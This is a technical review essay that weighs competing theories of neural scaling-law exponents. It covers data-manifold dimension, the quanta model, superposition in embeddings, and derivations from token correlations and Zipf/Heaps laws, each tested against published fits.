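One of the six tests from the animal dispute is that a derivation's premises should not already contain the exponent. The manifold derivation does better on this test than any derivation of the animal exponent, because counting cells assumes no power law in the data. But the argument becomes circular if researchers use the formula in reverse, to calculate the dimension from the exponent. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), for example, calculates the intrinsic dimension as 2/α from published exponents. Kaplan's 0.076 gives a dimension of 26 for language, while Hoffmann's results give 5.7. The paper attributes the larger figure to under-trained models. A dimension obtained this way cannot support the theory, because the formula would fit any measured exponent.

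The first test, that a power law should fit better than its rivals, fails on at least one task. Kam and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face. The loss fell exponentially with the network's width, and a power law with a floor fitted clearly worse. The usual estimate of the dimension is undefined for the exact solution to this task, because each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away. For a trained network, the estimator gave 68 dimensions for points in a 64-dimensional space. Modular addition has no smooth function to approximate, so the result limits the theory's scope without refuting it. Text also consists of separate tokens, and it is not obvious that they lie on a manifold either.

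Smoothness is even harder to measure independently than d. If a function is rough, smaller cells help less. Succi and colleagues account for this with a factor h, which is 1 for smooth functions and 1/3 for the velocity of a turbulent fluid, and give the exponent as 4h/d. Havrilla and Liao's proof gives 2h/d for rough functions, because a flat piece fits these no better than a constant does. With h = 1/3 and d = 20, the formulas give 0.07 and 0.03. Nobody knows the value of h for language, and if h can be chosen freely, it can be made to match almost any low exponent. One check is to infer smoothness separately from the exponents for model size and for data. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) did this for language models that send each token through only some of their parts, and the two estimates did not quite agree.

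The theory predicts more than one number. It correctly predicted the effect of changing the loss function, and Sharma and Kaplan confirmed that the range of sizes over which the power law holds grows with d, although they had to extrapolate for small d. Its prediction of how the two loss exponents are related is less successful. Havrilla and Liao's formulas imply that the exponent for data is always smaller than the one for model size, but Kaplan's values are 0.095 for data and 0.076 for size. Sharma and Kaplan had already noticed that data exponents are slightly larger in almost all cases, contrary to classical expectations.

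Bahri and colleagues came closest to an intervention on real data. When they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, the data exponent changed strongly. This makes sense if d is the cause, because noise moves each picture off its thin surface in every direction. When they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader groups, the loss changed but the exponent did not. This second result fits the idea that a network learns the shape of the inputs whatever the task. It fits less well with Sharma and Kaplan's description of the manifold, which contains only the features relevant to the task, since a coarser task might need fewer features.

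A stricter test would change d by a known amount and compare the new exponent with the predicted one. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports something similar for sparse autoencoders, networks that break another network's activations into simpler features. On artificial manifolds with at least seven dimensions, d alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in the exponent, and curvature alone 9 per cent. In Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, the effects of dimension and curvature could not be told apart.

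According to Sharma and Kaplan, architecture should affect the exponent only through d. In one of their particle processes with d = 5, Bahl and colleagues found a data exponent of 1.93 for a plain network and 1.30 for a specialised transformer. The transformer was hard to tune, which may explain the gap, but even then its exponent is not a property of the data alone.

Rival theories also give the same exponents without any manifold. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) sum an unlearned tail as Bahri and colleagues did, but over separate patterns. The k-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−a), and the exponent for data is then (a − 1)/a. If a is 1.1, the exponent is 0.09, the same as for a smooth manifold of 44 dimensions, so we could not tell from a measured exponent of 0.09 which account is right.

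## Deriving the exponent from skills and features inside the network

The manifold argument derives the loss exponent from the shape of the data but does not describe what a network does with its parameters. By Craver's standard, an explanation has to describe working parts, as the vessel-network model describes arteries and capillaries. There are two candidate explanations of this kind for neural networks. One attributes the loss to skills the network has not yet learned, and the other to interference between the features it has stored.

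### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call the skills quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in indivisible amounts. A quantum might retrieve a fact, add two numbers or continue a numbered list. The model assumes that a network has either learned a quantum or not, and that it learns the most useful quanta first. It also assumes that the frequencies with which predictions call on the quanta follow a power law. The k-th most used quantum matters for a share of predictions

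p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one quantum, and learning any quantum lowers the loss on its predictions by the same amount. The loss above the floor is then proportional to the share of predictions whose quantum the network hasn't learned. After the network learns the first n quanta, that share is the sum over the remaining quanta, which falls as n^(−α), as the tail did for kernel spectra.

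If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so α_N = α.

For data, suppose that a network learns a quantum only after seeing τ examples that use it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of quantum k, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Since p_n falls as n^(−(α+1)), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls with an exponent of

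α_D = α/(α+1).

The exponents for parameters and data differ because each new quantum needs as many parameters as the last one but more data, since it is rarer. Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent for training steps as for data if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k.

Under some other assumptions, the power law is only approximate. If a model without the right quantum relies on how common the token is, its loss on those predictions is −log p_k, which is larger for rarer quanta. The total loss then contains an extra term proportional to n^(−α)·log n.

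### Ten abrupt steps

Suppose, for example, that α is 0.5 and there are infinitely many quanta. Each prediction has a loss of 1 until the network learns its quantum and 0 afterwards. A quantum takes 1,000 parameters and 100 examples to learn.

| Quanta learned | Parameters needed | Examples needed | Share of predictions using the newest quantum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 261 | 38.3% | 0.617 |
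| 2 | 2,000 | 739 | 13.5% | 0.482 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,357 | 7.4% | 0.408 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2,090 | 4.8% | 0.360 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2,921 | 3.4% | 0.326 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 3,839 | 2.6% | 0.300 |
| 7 | 7,000 | 4,838 | 2.1% | 0.279 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 5,911 | 1.7% | 0.262 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 7,053 | 1.4% | 0.248 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 8,261 | 1.2% | 0.236 |

If data are the scarce resource, predictions that use the seventh quantum keep a loss of 1 until the training set reaches about 4,800 examples, when their loss drops to 0. The average loss also falls in steps, but the later ones are too small to see on a log-log plot. The first quantum removes 38 per cent of the loss, the tenth removes 5 per cent of what is left, and the hundredth removes about 0.5 per cent.

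The loss curve approaches its power law gradually. Its exponent against the number of parameters is 0.42 between 1 and 10 quanta and 0.49 between 10 and 100 quanta. Against the number of examples, the exponent between 10 and 100 quanta is 0.33, as the formula α/(α+1) predicts.

### The gap between the two exponents

The model implies that the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent, and that we can calculate one from the other. The table compares the calculated data exponent with published fits to language models.

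| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent, predicted | Data exponent, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Farseer, additive formula | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Farseer, coupled formula | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| SK-Grid, additive formula | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| SK-Grid, coupled formula | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

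The fitted data exponent is higher than predicted in every row, though the rows are not independent, since the seven fits describe four sets of models. Michaud and colleagues made a similar comparison with the exponents published by 2023. Most of those from one early study had the expected order, and the original Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their formula than to being equal. They judged the evidence too messy to support or contradict the model. The Chinchilla fit was later corrected, and its exponents no longer favour the model.

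One possible reason is that the derivation treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of quanta. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, larger networks also learn more from the same data.

### A task made of subtasks

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 binary digits. Exactly one of the first 500 digits is a 1, and its position identifies one of 500 subtasks. The other 100 digits are random. Each subtask is to determine whether the sum of three particular digits among those 100 is odd or even. The kth most common subtask appears with frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), so α is 0.4.

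Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units on this task, using 10,000 to 5 million training examples. The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. On any one subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency.

The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one 0.45. Learning time grew as p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1), so rare subtasks took less time than expected, but correcting for this would raise the prediction only to about 0.35. When Michaud and colleagues varied α, the parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The data exponent was well above the prediction when α was small, which they attribute to stopping training before the networks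 had learned every subtask they could.

The limited number of subtasks may also contribute. The derivation assumes an infinite tail of unlearned quanta, but here the tail ends at subtask 500. Summing the frequencies gives a local slope against the number learned that is already about 0.67, instead of 0.4, after the first 50 subtasks. This is a finite-size correction, like the one that raised the vessel-network model's exponent from 0.75 to 0.81.

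The best evidence for the mechanism is that the number of subtasks learned, including those learned after the stopping point, grew approximately as D^(1/(α+1)), as predicted.

### Language models, token by token

Language has no labelled subtasks, so Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same collection of text. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Across the six smallest models, the average loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 as the number of parameters grew. They left out the largest model, which did not fit the trend.

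Most tokens had a loss close to zero, and larger models had more such tokens. The average loss comes mainly from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning that the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. Michaud and colleagues report that the losses do not form two groups, as they should if every token were simply learned or unlearned.

For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling the sudden cases monogenic because they would depend on a single quantum and the gradual ones polygenic because they would depend on many. This can explain the gradual curves, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a token that depends on enough quanta can have a loss curve of almost any smoothness. Michaud and colleagues accept that a smooth process might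 be a simpler description. They also note that some sudden drops could be noise, because they trained only one model of each size.

### Looking for quanta in the gradients

The most direct attempt to find quanta used gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how each parameter should change to improve that prediction. If the model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should be similar. Michaud and colleagues calculated gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, then used a clustering program to group tokens with similar gradients.

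Many of the groups made sense. In one group, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers, with different numbers in each example. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one group consisted of commas after phrases such as "One day". Most groups in the Pythia model consisted of a single repeated token, but the model usually predicted that token for a consistent reason.

Michaud and colleagues then compared the sizes of the groups with the theory's prediction. For an exponent of 0.083, the theory predicts that group size falls in proportion to rank raised to the power −1.08. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, they measured a power of −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and called the result very roughly compatible with the theory.

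The agreement is weaker than it looks from the two powers, because the loss exponent is the power minus 1. A power of 1.24 implies a loss exponent of 0.24, about three times the measured 0.083. Halving the reducible loss takes about 18 times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.24 and about 4,200 times as many with 0.083. An uncertainty of 0.2 in the power allows any loss exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, which covers nearly every value published for language models. When Michaud and colleagues tried the method on sparse parity, where they knew the power was 1.4, they measured about 1.1.

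The method also finds only skills the model already has, because a model has no mechanism to compare for predictions it gets wrong. But the theory derives the loss from the skills the model lacks. The experiment therefore shows that groups of related predictions exist and vary widely in size, but not that the groups are indivisible or that their frequencies explain the scaling exponent.

### Proofs in restricted settings

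Cagnetta and colleagues list three settings in which theorists have since proved the quanta picture. The simplest is a memory that learns to pair each input with a label and stores the pairs in a square table of numbers, d rows by d columns. As *A Tale of Tails* (2024) reports, Cabannes and colleagues showed that if the inputs appear with frequencies proportional to k^(−β), the error after T examples is

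T^(−(1−1/β)) + d^(−c).

Setting β to α + 1 turns the first exponent into α/(α+1), the quanta model's exponent for data. The exponent for memory size, c, depends on the rule for storing pairs in the memory, so data frequencies alone do not determine it, contrary to the simple counting argument for parameters.

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), Nam and colleagues solved a simplified model of the multitask sparse parity problem and gave the exponents and prefactors for training time, data, parameters and compute.

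Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, studied a student network learning from a teacher network with many neurons, whose contributions to the teacher's output fall as a power law. The student learns each teacher neuron abruptly, but at different times, and these transitions add up to a smooth scaling law.

All three problems already contain a power law. The proofs show that the mechanism works on data with the right structure, but they don't show that language has this structure.

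In *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, Ari Brill tries to derive the structure instead by modeling data with percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how randomly connected points join into clusters. Depending on the connections, the data form either one dominant manifold of low dimension or separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. The manifold theory would apply in the first case and the quanta theory in the second. Brill describes predictions for language models as a next step.

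The exponent also depends on the order in which a network learns skills. Wang proves that if a network can skip valuable skills, the frequencies no longer determine the exponent. Suppose the value of a skill falls as the 1.6 power of its rank, so a network that learned every skill in order would have an exponent of 0.6. If the rank of the first skill a network hasn't learned grows only as the 0.25 power of its resources, the exponent can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on which later skills it has learned.

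### More features than dimensions

In the quanta model, a network either has room for a skill or it doesn't. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that language models instead represent more features than they have dimensions, which causes errors.

A token's embedding is a vector of m numbers, where m is the model's width. At most m such vectors can be perpendicular to one another, and typical models have more than 50,000 tokens but a width of at most a few thousand, so many embeddings have to overlap. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition.

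To see how overlap causes errors, suppose that only feature j is present. The network checks for feature i by measuring how far the stored vector points in the direction of i. The result should be zero, but it equals the overlap between the directions of i and j, so the squared error is the square of the overlap.

The size of the overlap follows from geometry. Take a vector of length 1 and m perpendicular axes. The squares of its components along the axes add up to 1, so the average squared component is 1/m. If the features' directions are spread evenly, their squared overlaps are also about 1/m. A cleverer arrangement does not help much. Among ν vectors of length 1, the largest overlap is at least

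√((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))),

which is close to 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions the formula gives 0.0313, and 1/√m is 0.0316. The loss from overlaps is therefore proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. The frequencies of the features do not affect this exponent.

Only about m²/2 directions can all keep their overlaps this small. The network fits rarer features into the remaining space, where they overlap heavily. If feature frequencies fall with rank i as i^(−a), the frequencies of these rarer features add up to about m^(−2(a−1)). In experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the exponent for width was close to 1 or 2(a − 1), whichever was larger. The second is larger when a is above 1.5. They did not derive this rule, and they say they cannot predict exactly where the exponent switches from 1 to 2(a − 1).

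Without superposition, the network stores only the m most frequent features, and the loss is the sum of the other features' frequencies. The exponent is then a − 1, as in the quanta model.

### Switching superposition on and off

Liu and colleagues tested this on small networks that compress 10,240 artificial features into 8 to 1,024 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks a network's parameters. Networks trained with positive weight decay stored about as many features as they had dimensions, while those trained with negative weight decay, which pushes every feature's vector towards a length of 1, stored all the features.

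The experiments used three sets of feature frequencies. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the frequencies did. With strong superposition, it followed a power law for all three sets, with width exponents of 1.0 for power-law frequencies, 1.01 for exponential ones and 0.89 for linearly decreasing ones. Losses were also lower with strong superposition.

This experiment comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because the data and the widths stayed the same while the way the network stored features changed. It is good evidence that overlap sets the loss in this network. But the network only copies its input and has no layers that process text, so the experiment can't show how much of a language model's loss comes from how it stores features.

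### The test on real models

For real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined the output matrix, which holds one vector per token. They used four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token's vector had a length well above zero, which indicates strong superposition. Token frequency was roughly proportional to 1/rank, so a is about 1 and the predicted exponent for width is 1. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were noisy.

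They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted it as a power of width plus a constant floor, which gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, they multiplied the corrected parameter exponent of 0.35 by 2.52, because parameters grow as the 2.52 power of width. This gave a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both values are near 1, but the fit had 18 adjustable numbers, 16 of which were floors, one for each pairing of a model family with a collection of text. Earlier fits showed that changing the floor can change the exponent a great deal. The Pythia models, which both theories cite, illustrate this. Michaud and colleagues fitted them without a floor and found a parameter exponent of 0.083. The fit by Liu and colleagues implies about 0.36, since parameters grow as roughly the 2.5 power of width in these families. If 0.36 is right, the quanta theory predicts that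 the sizes of its gradient groups fall as the 1.36 power of rank. The measured power is 1.24, slightly closer to 1.36 than to the 1.08 implied by Michaud and colleagues' exponent.

Larger models usually have more layers as well as greater width. Liu and colleagues assumed, without deriving it, that the loss from limited depth falls in a similar way to the loss from limited width. Liu and Gore later argued that it falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, because the layers average out one another's errors. The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ. For a fixed N, the sum of the width and depth terms is smallest when the width m and the depth ℓ grow in proportion, so N grows as m³ and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). This gives their parameter exponent of exactly 1/3. Their data exponent of 1/3 comes from a separate argument about softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into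 probabilities.

The result depends on the claim about layers. Liu and Gore describe an alternative in which layers act as small steps of one smooth process and the depth term falls as ℓ^(−3). The same calculation would then give a parameter exponent of 3/7 (about 0.43). They prefer averaging because it fits the measurements better.

They also calculate that the best ratio of width to depth for Chinchilla is about 64, and the real models cluster near it. This is weak support, because any ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent.

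Larger models may provide a stronger test. Liu and colleagues observe that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters have grown mainly by adding layers, so they expect limited depth to matter more than limited width in that range.

### Observing the parts directly

Anatomists can measure a vessel's radius without knowing the animal's metabolic rate, and both accounts of neural networks need something similar.

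The superposition account is easier to test, because a model's width is a design choice and anyone can calculate the overlaps between an open model's vectors exactly, without measuring its loss. Liu and colleagues did so and found that the overlaps shrank with width, as the theory requires. However, random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so this result was largely to be expected. The measurement confirms a premise of the account but gives little evidence that the overlaps cause the loss in real models.

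That would take an experiment like the one with weight decay, run on language models, that changes the overlaps while keeping the width the same. The closest evidence Liu and colleagues offer is nGPT, an architecture that keeps its vectors at a fixed length, performs better and trains faster. They suggest that these gains come from encouraging superposition, but they did not test this.

Tokens may also be the wrong features to count. Models store more abstract concepts too, and nobody knows how many. A model with a width of 1,000 can keep about 500,000 directions nearly perpendicular, which is more than enough for its tokens. If it stores many millions of concepts, most would lie beyond that limit, and the exponent could depend on their frequencies after all.

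Researchers have observed individual candidate quanta but have not counted them. Michaud and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, parts of a network that continue a sequence by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. Induction heads form abruptly during training, much as a quantum should. But the gradient experiment excluded tokens that a model could predict by such copying, partly because those tokens were so common that they might have hidden other skills.

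Sparse autoencoders, which separate out a network's features, might provide a way to count them. But Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) point out in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that some features may be manifolds with several dimensions instead of single directions. An autoencoder can then use many of its units to cover one manifold, and so find far fewer features than it has units. The number of units is therefore not a reliable count of features, and it is even less reliable as a count of skills.

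*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on interpretability research, accepts that networks represent many variables as directions but questions whether everything a network computes breaks down into such features. The quanta model relies on an even stronger claim, that everything a network learns comes in indivisible pieces. Michaud and colleagues themselves said this was probably their riskiest assumption.

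## Predicting the exponent from the statistics of text

The manifold theory depends on the dimension of language data and the quanta model on the frequencies of a network's skills, and both are hard to measure. Cagnetta and colleagues instead use two properties that can be estimated from the text and from trained networks. One is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance, and the other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding passage gets longer. They calculate the data exponent from these two rates, using a formula with no adjustable parameters.

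### From pairs of tokens to a loss exponent

In a story, the word "dragon" makes "knight" more likely ten tokens later. Cagnetta and colleagues measure such correlations by building a table of all token pairs for each distance n. Each entry is the frequency of a pair at that distance minus the frequency expected if the two tokens were independent. They use the table's largest singular value, which is the strength of its strongest pattern, as the measure of correlation, and assume that it falls as n^(−β).

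A network sees only a sample of the language. With D tokens of training text, the random error in an estimated frequency shrinks as D^(−1/2), and a correlation weaker than this error is lost in the noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the greatest distance over which the network can learn anything, its horizon:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

If β is 0.88, tokens ten times further apart have a correlation about 7.6 times weaker, so detecting it takes about 58 times as much text.

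The second assumption concerns H_n, the uncertainty about the next token for a reader who knows the previous n tokens. No model restricted to those tokens can have a lower loss. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that H_n falls towards the irreducible loss, E, as a power of n, so that H_n − E ∝ n^(−γ). If a network makes the best use of every token within its horizon and none of the tokens beyond it, its loss is H_n at the horizon, and

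L − E ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β).

Real networks use the tokens within their horizon imperfectly. If the resulting loss shrinks as D^(−δ) for tokens at a fixed distance, the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The formula γ/(2β) therefore holds only if learning within the horizon is fast enough to make δ the larger of the two. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this condition to fail for shallow networks and for models with fixed features.

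### Measurements on two kinds of text

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Most of the networks had about 98 million parameters. To make the amount of data the only limit on performance, they also tried larger networks, tuned the training settings for each dataset size, and usually trained each network on the same text 8 to 20 times.

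They calculated β by counting token pairs. They could not calculate γ this way because the number of possible passages grows exponentially with length, so they trained a network on the largest dataset and used its loss after n tokens as an estimate of H_n. The table compares the predicted exponents with 95 per cent intervals for the exponents of the measured loss curves. Each fit starts from the smallest dataset.

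| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to 5 dataset sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to 8 dataset sizes | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted to 12 dataset sizes | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

Every fitted interval overlaps the predicted one. This is impressive for a formula with no adjustable parameters, but the WikiText prediction is imprecise. Its range implies that halving the reducible loss takes between about 65 and 390 times as much text. The formula also correctly predicts which of the two corpora has the larger exponent, but a random guess would be right half the time.

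On TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls as larger datasets are added to the fit, and with 12 dataset sizes its interval barely includes the predicted value. Cagnetta and colleagues expect a departure from the prediction once the horizon approaches the length of the longest passage a network can take as input. A loss floor would also flatten the curve.

### Many curves or one slope

The theory also predicts how the loss depends on the position in a passage. Let L_n be the loss on tokens for which the network can see exactly n previous tokens. As training data grows, each L_n falls and then levels off at H_n, later for larger n. According to the theory, all these curves have the same shape:

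L_n(D) = n^(−γ)·ℓ(D/n^(2β)),

where ℓ is a single function. With the TinyStories exponents, the curve for 16 tokens should be the curve for 4 tokens moved down by a factor of 1.6 and to the right by a factor of 11.5. Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the curves in this way, and they fell close to a single line on both corpora, an effect that physicists call a collapse.

The collapse is a stronger test than the slope, which depends only on the ratio of γ to β. Doubling both exponents would leave the predicted slope unchanged, but the curves would have to move twice as far on the logarithmic axes. The collapse therefore tests the two exponents separately, at many passage lengths.

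However, the test can't always determine γ and β separately. Where n is beyond the horizon, the theory puts all the curves on the same sloping line. Sliding a straight line along itself leaves it unchanged, so any pair of exponents with the right ratio makes the curves coincide there. Only the curves that have begun to level off can separate γ from β, and on WikiText the curves for more than 32 tokens hardly bend.

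Cagnetta and colleagues tested how sensitive the collapse was by changing one exponent at a time and judging the result by eye. On TinyStories, the collapse got worse when β left the range 0.82 to 0.94 or γ left the range 0.31 to 0.34. Because changing one exponent also changes the ratio, changing both in proportion would show more clearly how much the bends contribute.

One architecture, modelled on Meta's Llama, did not fit the formula. When these networks were trained on TinyStories, the collapse looked sharpest with β between 0.6 and 0.7. The formula gives a loss exponent of 0.25 for β = 0.65, but the measured loss was still consistent with 0.185. The collapse and the slope therefore imply different values of β, even though β should depend only on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

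### Reading γ from trained networks

The least independent input is γ, because it comes from the losses of the same kind of network whose scaling the theory predicts. But γ describes how the loss changes with passage length at one dataset size, while the data exponent describes how it changes with dataset size, so the argument is not circular. If all networks of this kind missed the same patterns in the text, γ would partly reflect that failure. However, Cagnetta and colleagues got similar curves from two versions of GPT-2, Llama, Mamba (which is not a transformer) and a program that looks up how often passages occur.

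They also compared their values with an exponent of 0.23 that Takahira and colleagues obtained in 2016 by compressing text. That comparison is doubtful because, as Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, the older study measured how a compression program with a short, fixed context improved as it saw more text. The 0.23 is therefore closer in meaning to a learning-curve exponent than to γ.

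The loss floor causes a further difficulty. The theory describes H_n − E, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the losses without subtracting E. I think this harms their test less than it seems to, because if the loss equals H_n at the horizon, its local slope against D is the local slope of H_n against n divided by 2β, whatever the floor. But the slopes have to come from matching ranges of n. The horizon reaches a few tens of tokens, while the fit for γ covers 1 to 16 tokens on TinyStories and only the first three points on WikiText. The exponents 0.185 and 0.141 also can't be compared directly with those from formulas that include a floor, such as Chinchilla's.

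Lufkin and colleagues avoid having to estimate the floor, E, by measuring how much the loss falls when the context doubles in length. E cancels in the subtraction, so if H_n − E falls as n^(−γ), the gain from doubling does too. Using open models of up to 70 billion parameters, they found that the gains in long documents followed this pattern over many orders of magnitude in length. This supports one of the theory's two premises well beyond the range in which Cagnetta and colleagues tested it, but it does not test the loss exponent.

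### Beyond a few sentences

Cagnetta and colleagues put the largest horizon in the experiments at a few tens of tokens. Nakaishi (2026), in *SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド(Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language)*, a set of slides reviewing the paper, puts it at about ten and asks what happens when structures larger than a sentence begin to matter. Both figures are very small compared with the more than 100,000 tokens that current models can read.

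β seems to change with distance. On WikiText the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond it, and the published β comes from six points in the first range. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measures the information that one character carries about another in a large collection of web pages. At long distances this information falls slowly, as distance to the power −0.12. For weak correlations it is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the correlation would fall with an exponent of about 0.06. If tokens behaved the same way, doubling the horizon would take only about 9 per cent more text. The horizon would soon stop limiting the loss, and δ, which depends on the architecture, would set the exponent instead.

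However, Scheibner and colleagues measured characters rather than tokens, and in Wikipedia articles they saw signs of a more abrupt fall beyond about a thousand characters. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) indirectly supports a β near 1. It reports that the influence of earlier words falls with an average exponent of 1.04 across ten corpora, but it measures influence on a model's output rather than the frequencies of pairs.

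The assumption of fast learning has had one direct test. For passages of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues selected dataset sizes at which the horizon was already long enough, and measured how quickly the remaining loss shrank. At every length, it shrank faster than the formula requires. But the measured rates are uncertain, because Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate a floor for each curve and chose the one that made the line straightest. Scheibner and colleagues trained a model that approached its final loss on short contexts early in training and improved much more slowly on long ones. This supports the general picture but not the value of δ, because it concerns training time on a large dataset.

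Liu and Gore accept that the formula agrees with the early training of language models but say that later training follows a steeper law, with an exponent near 1/3 whatever the text. They suggest that both theories could be right, with the exponent depending on the data while a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and on the mathematics of softmax once the predictions become sharply peaked. The experiments also differ in that large models train on most of their text about once, so more data means more training, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues reused a fixed text until data was the only limit. None of the later works discussed here repeats Cagnetta and colleagues' training runs.

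### A route through word frequencies

In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) derives a data exponent without assuming anything about how correlations decay. The argument links four regularities that all involve the same exponent, here called λ.

1. Zipf's law: the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to k^(−1/λ), with λ between 0 and 1.
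2. Heaps' law: the number of different words in a text of t words grows as t^λ. If λ is 0.8, a text ten times as long has about 6.3 times as many different words.
3. Hilberg's hypothesis: the total uncertainty of a text has a part that grows in proportion to its length and a part that grows as t^λ.
4. Neural scaling: the second part adds less and less per word as the text gets longer, so the loss above the floor falls as D^(−(1−λ)).

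An artificial language called the Santa Fe process satisfies all four. Each token gives the number of a question and its yes-or-no answer. The answers are random but never change, so an answer is unpredictable when its question first comes up and predictable afterwards. New questions become rarer as the text goes on, so the loss falls. This is the quanta model with facts in place of skills, and the exponents are the same, 1 − λ for data and (1 − λ)/λ for parameters.

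If λ is 0.8, as estimated by compressing large collections of text, the predicted exponents are 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.076. Dębowski concludes that such derivations probably cannot explain the full variety of measured exponents.

For more general kinds of text, Dębowski proves only a lower limit on the loss, which makes 1 − λ the highest possible data exponent. The proof represents limited compute as a limit on information, a step that Dębowski considers fragile. Estimates of λ also vary with the method and the text. Lufkin and colleagues list values from 0.57 to 0.95, and Hilberg's original figure was 0.5, so the highest possible exponent could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5. That range includes nearly every published data exponent.

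Cagnetta and colleagues call the artificial language highly stylised and doubt how well it captures long-range dependencies. Even so, the two approaches are compatible. Cagnetta and colleagues' assumption about H_n is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis, with γ equal to 1 − λ. If the training text behaved like one long document, Dębowski's limit on the exponent would be γ, and the formula γ/(2β) is below that limit whenever β is greater than 1/2. When β is exactly 1/2, the horizon grows in proportion to the dataset, as if the network could use its whole training text as context. On TinyStories the limit is 0.325 and the measured exponent is about 0.18. On this reading, the gap arises because distant correlations are hard to detect in a finite sample.

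### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not cover model size. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive how the loss falls with width when word frequencies follow Zipf's law, and their predictions closely match experiments on two collections of real text. But their model predicts each token only from the one before it and keeps its embeddings fixed and random, so its horizon cannot grow. Nobody has yet combined the two calculations to cover both exponents of a language model.

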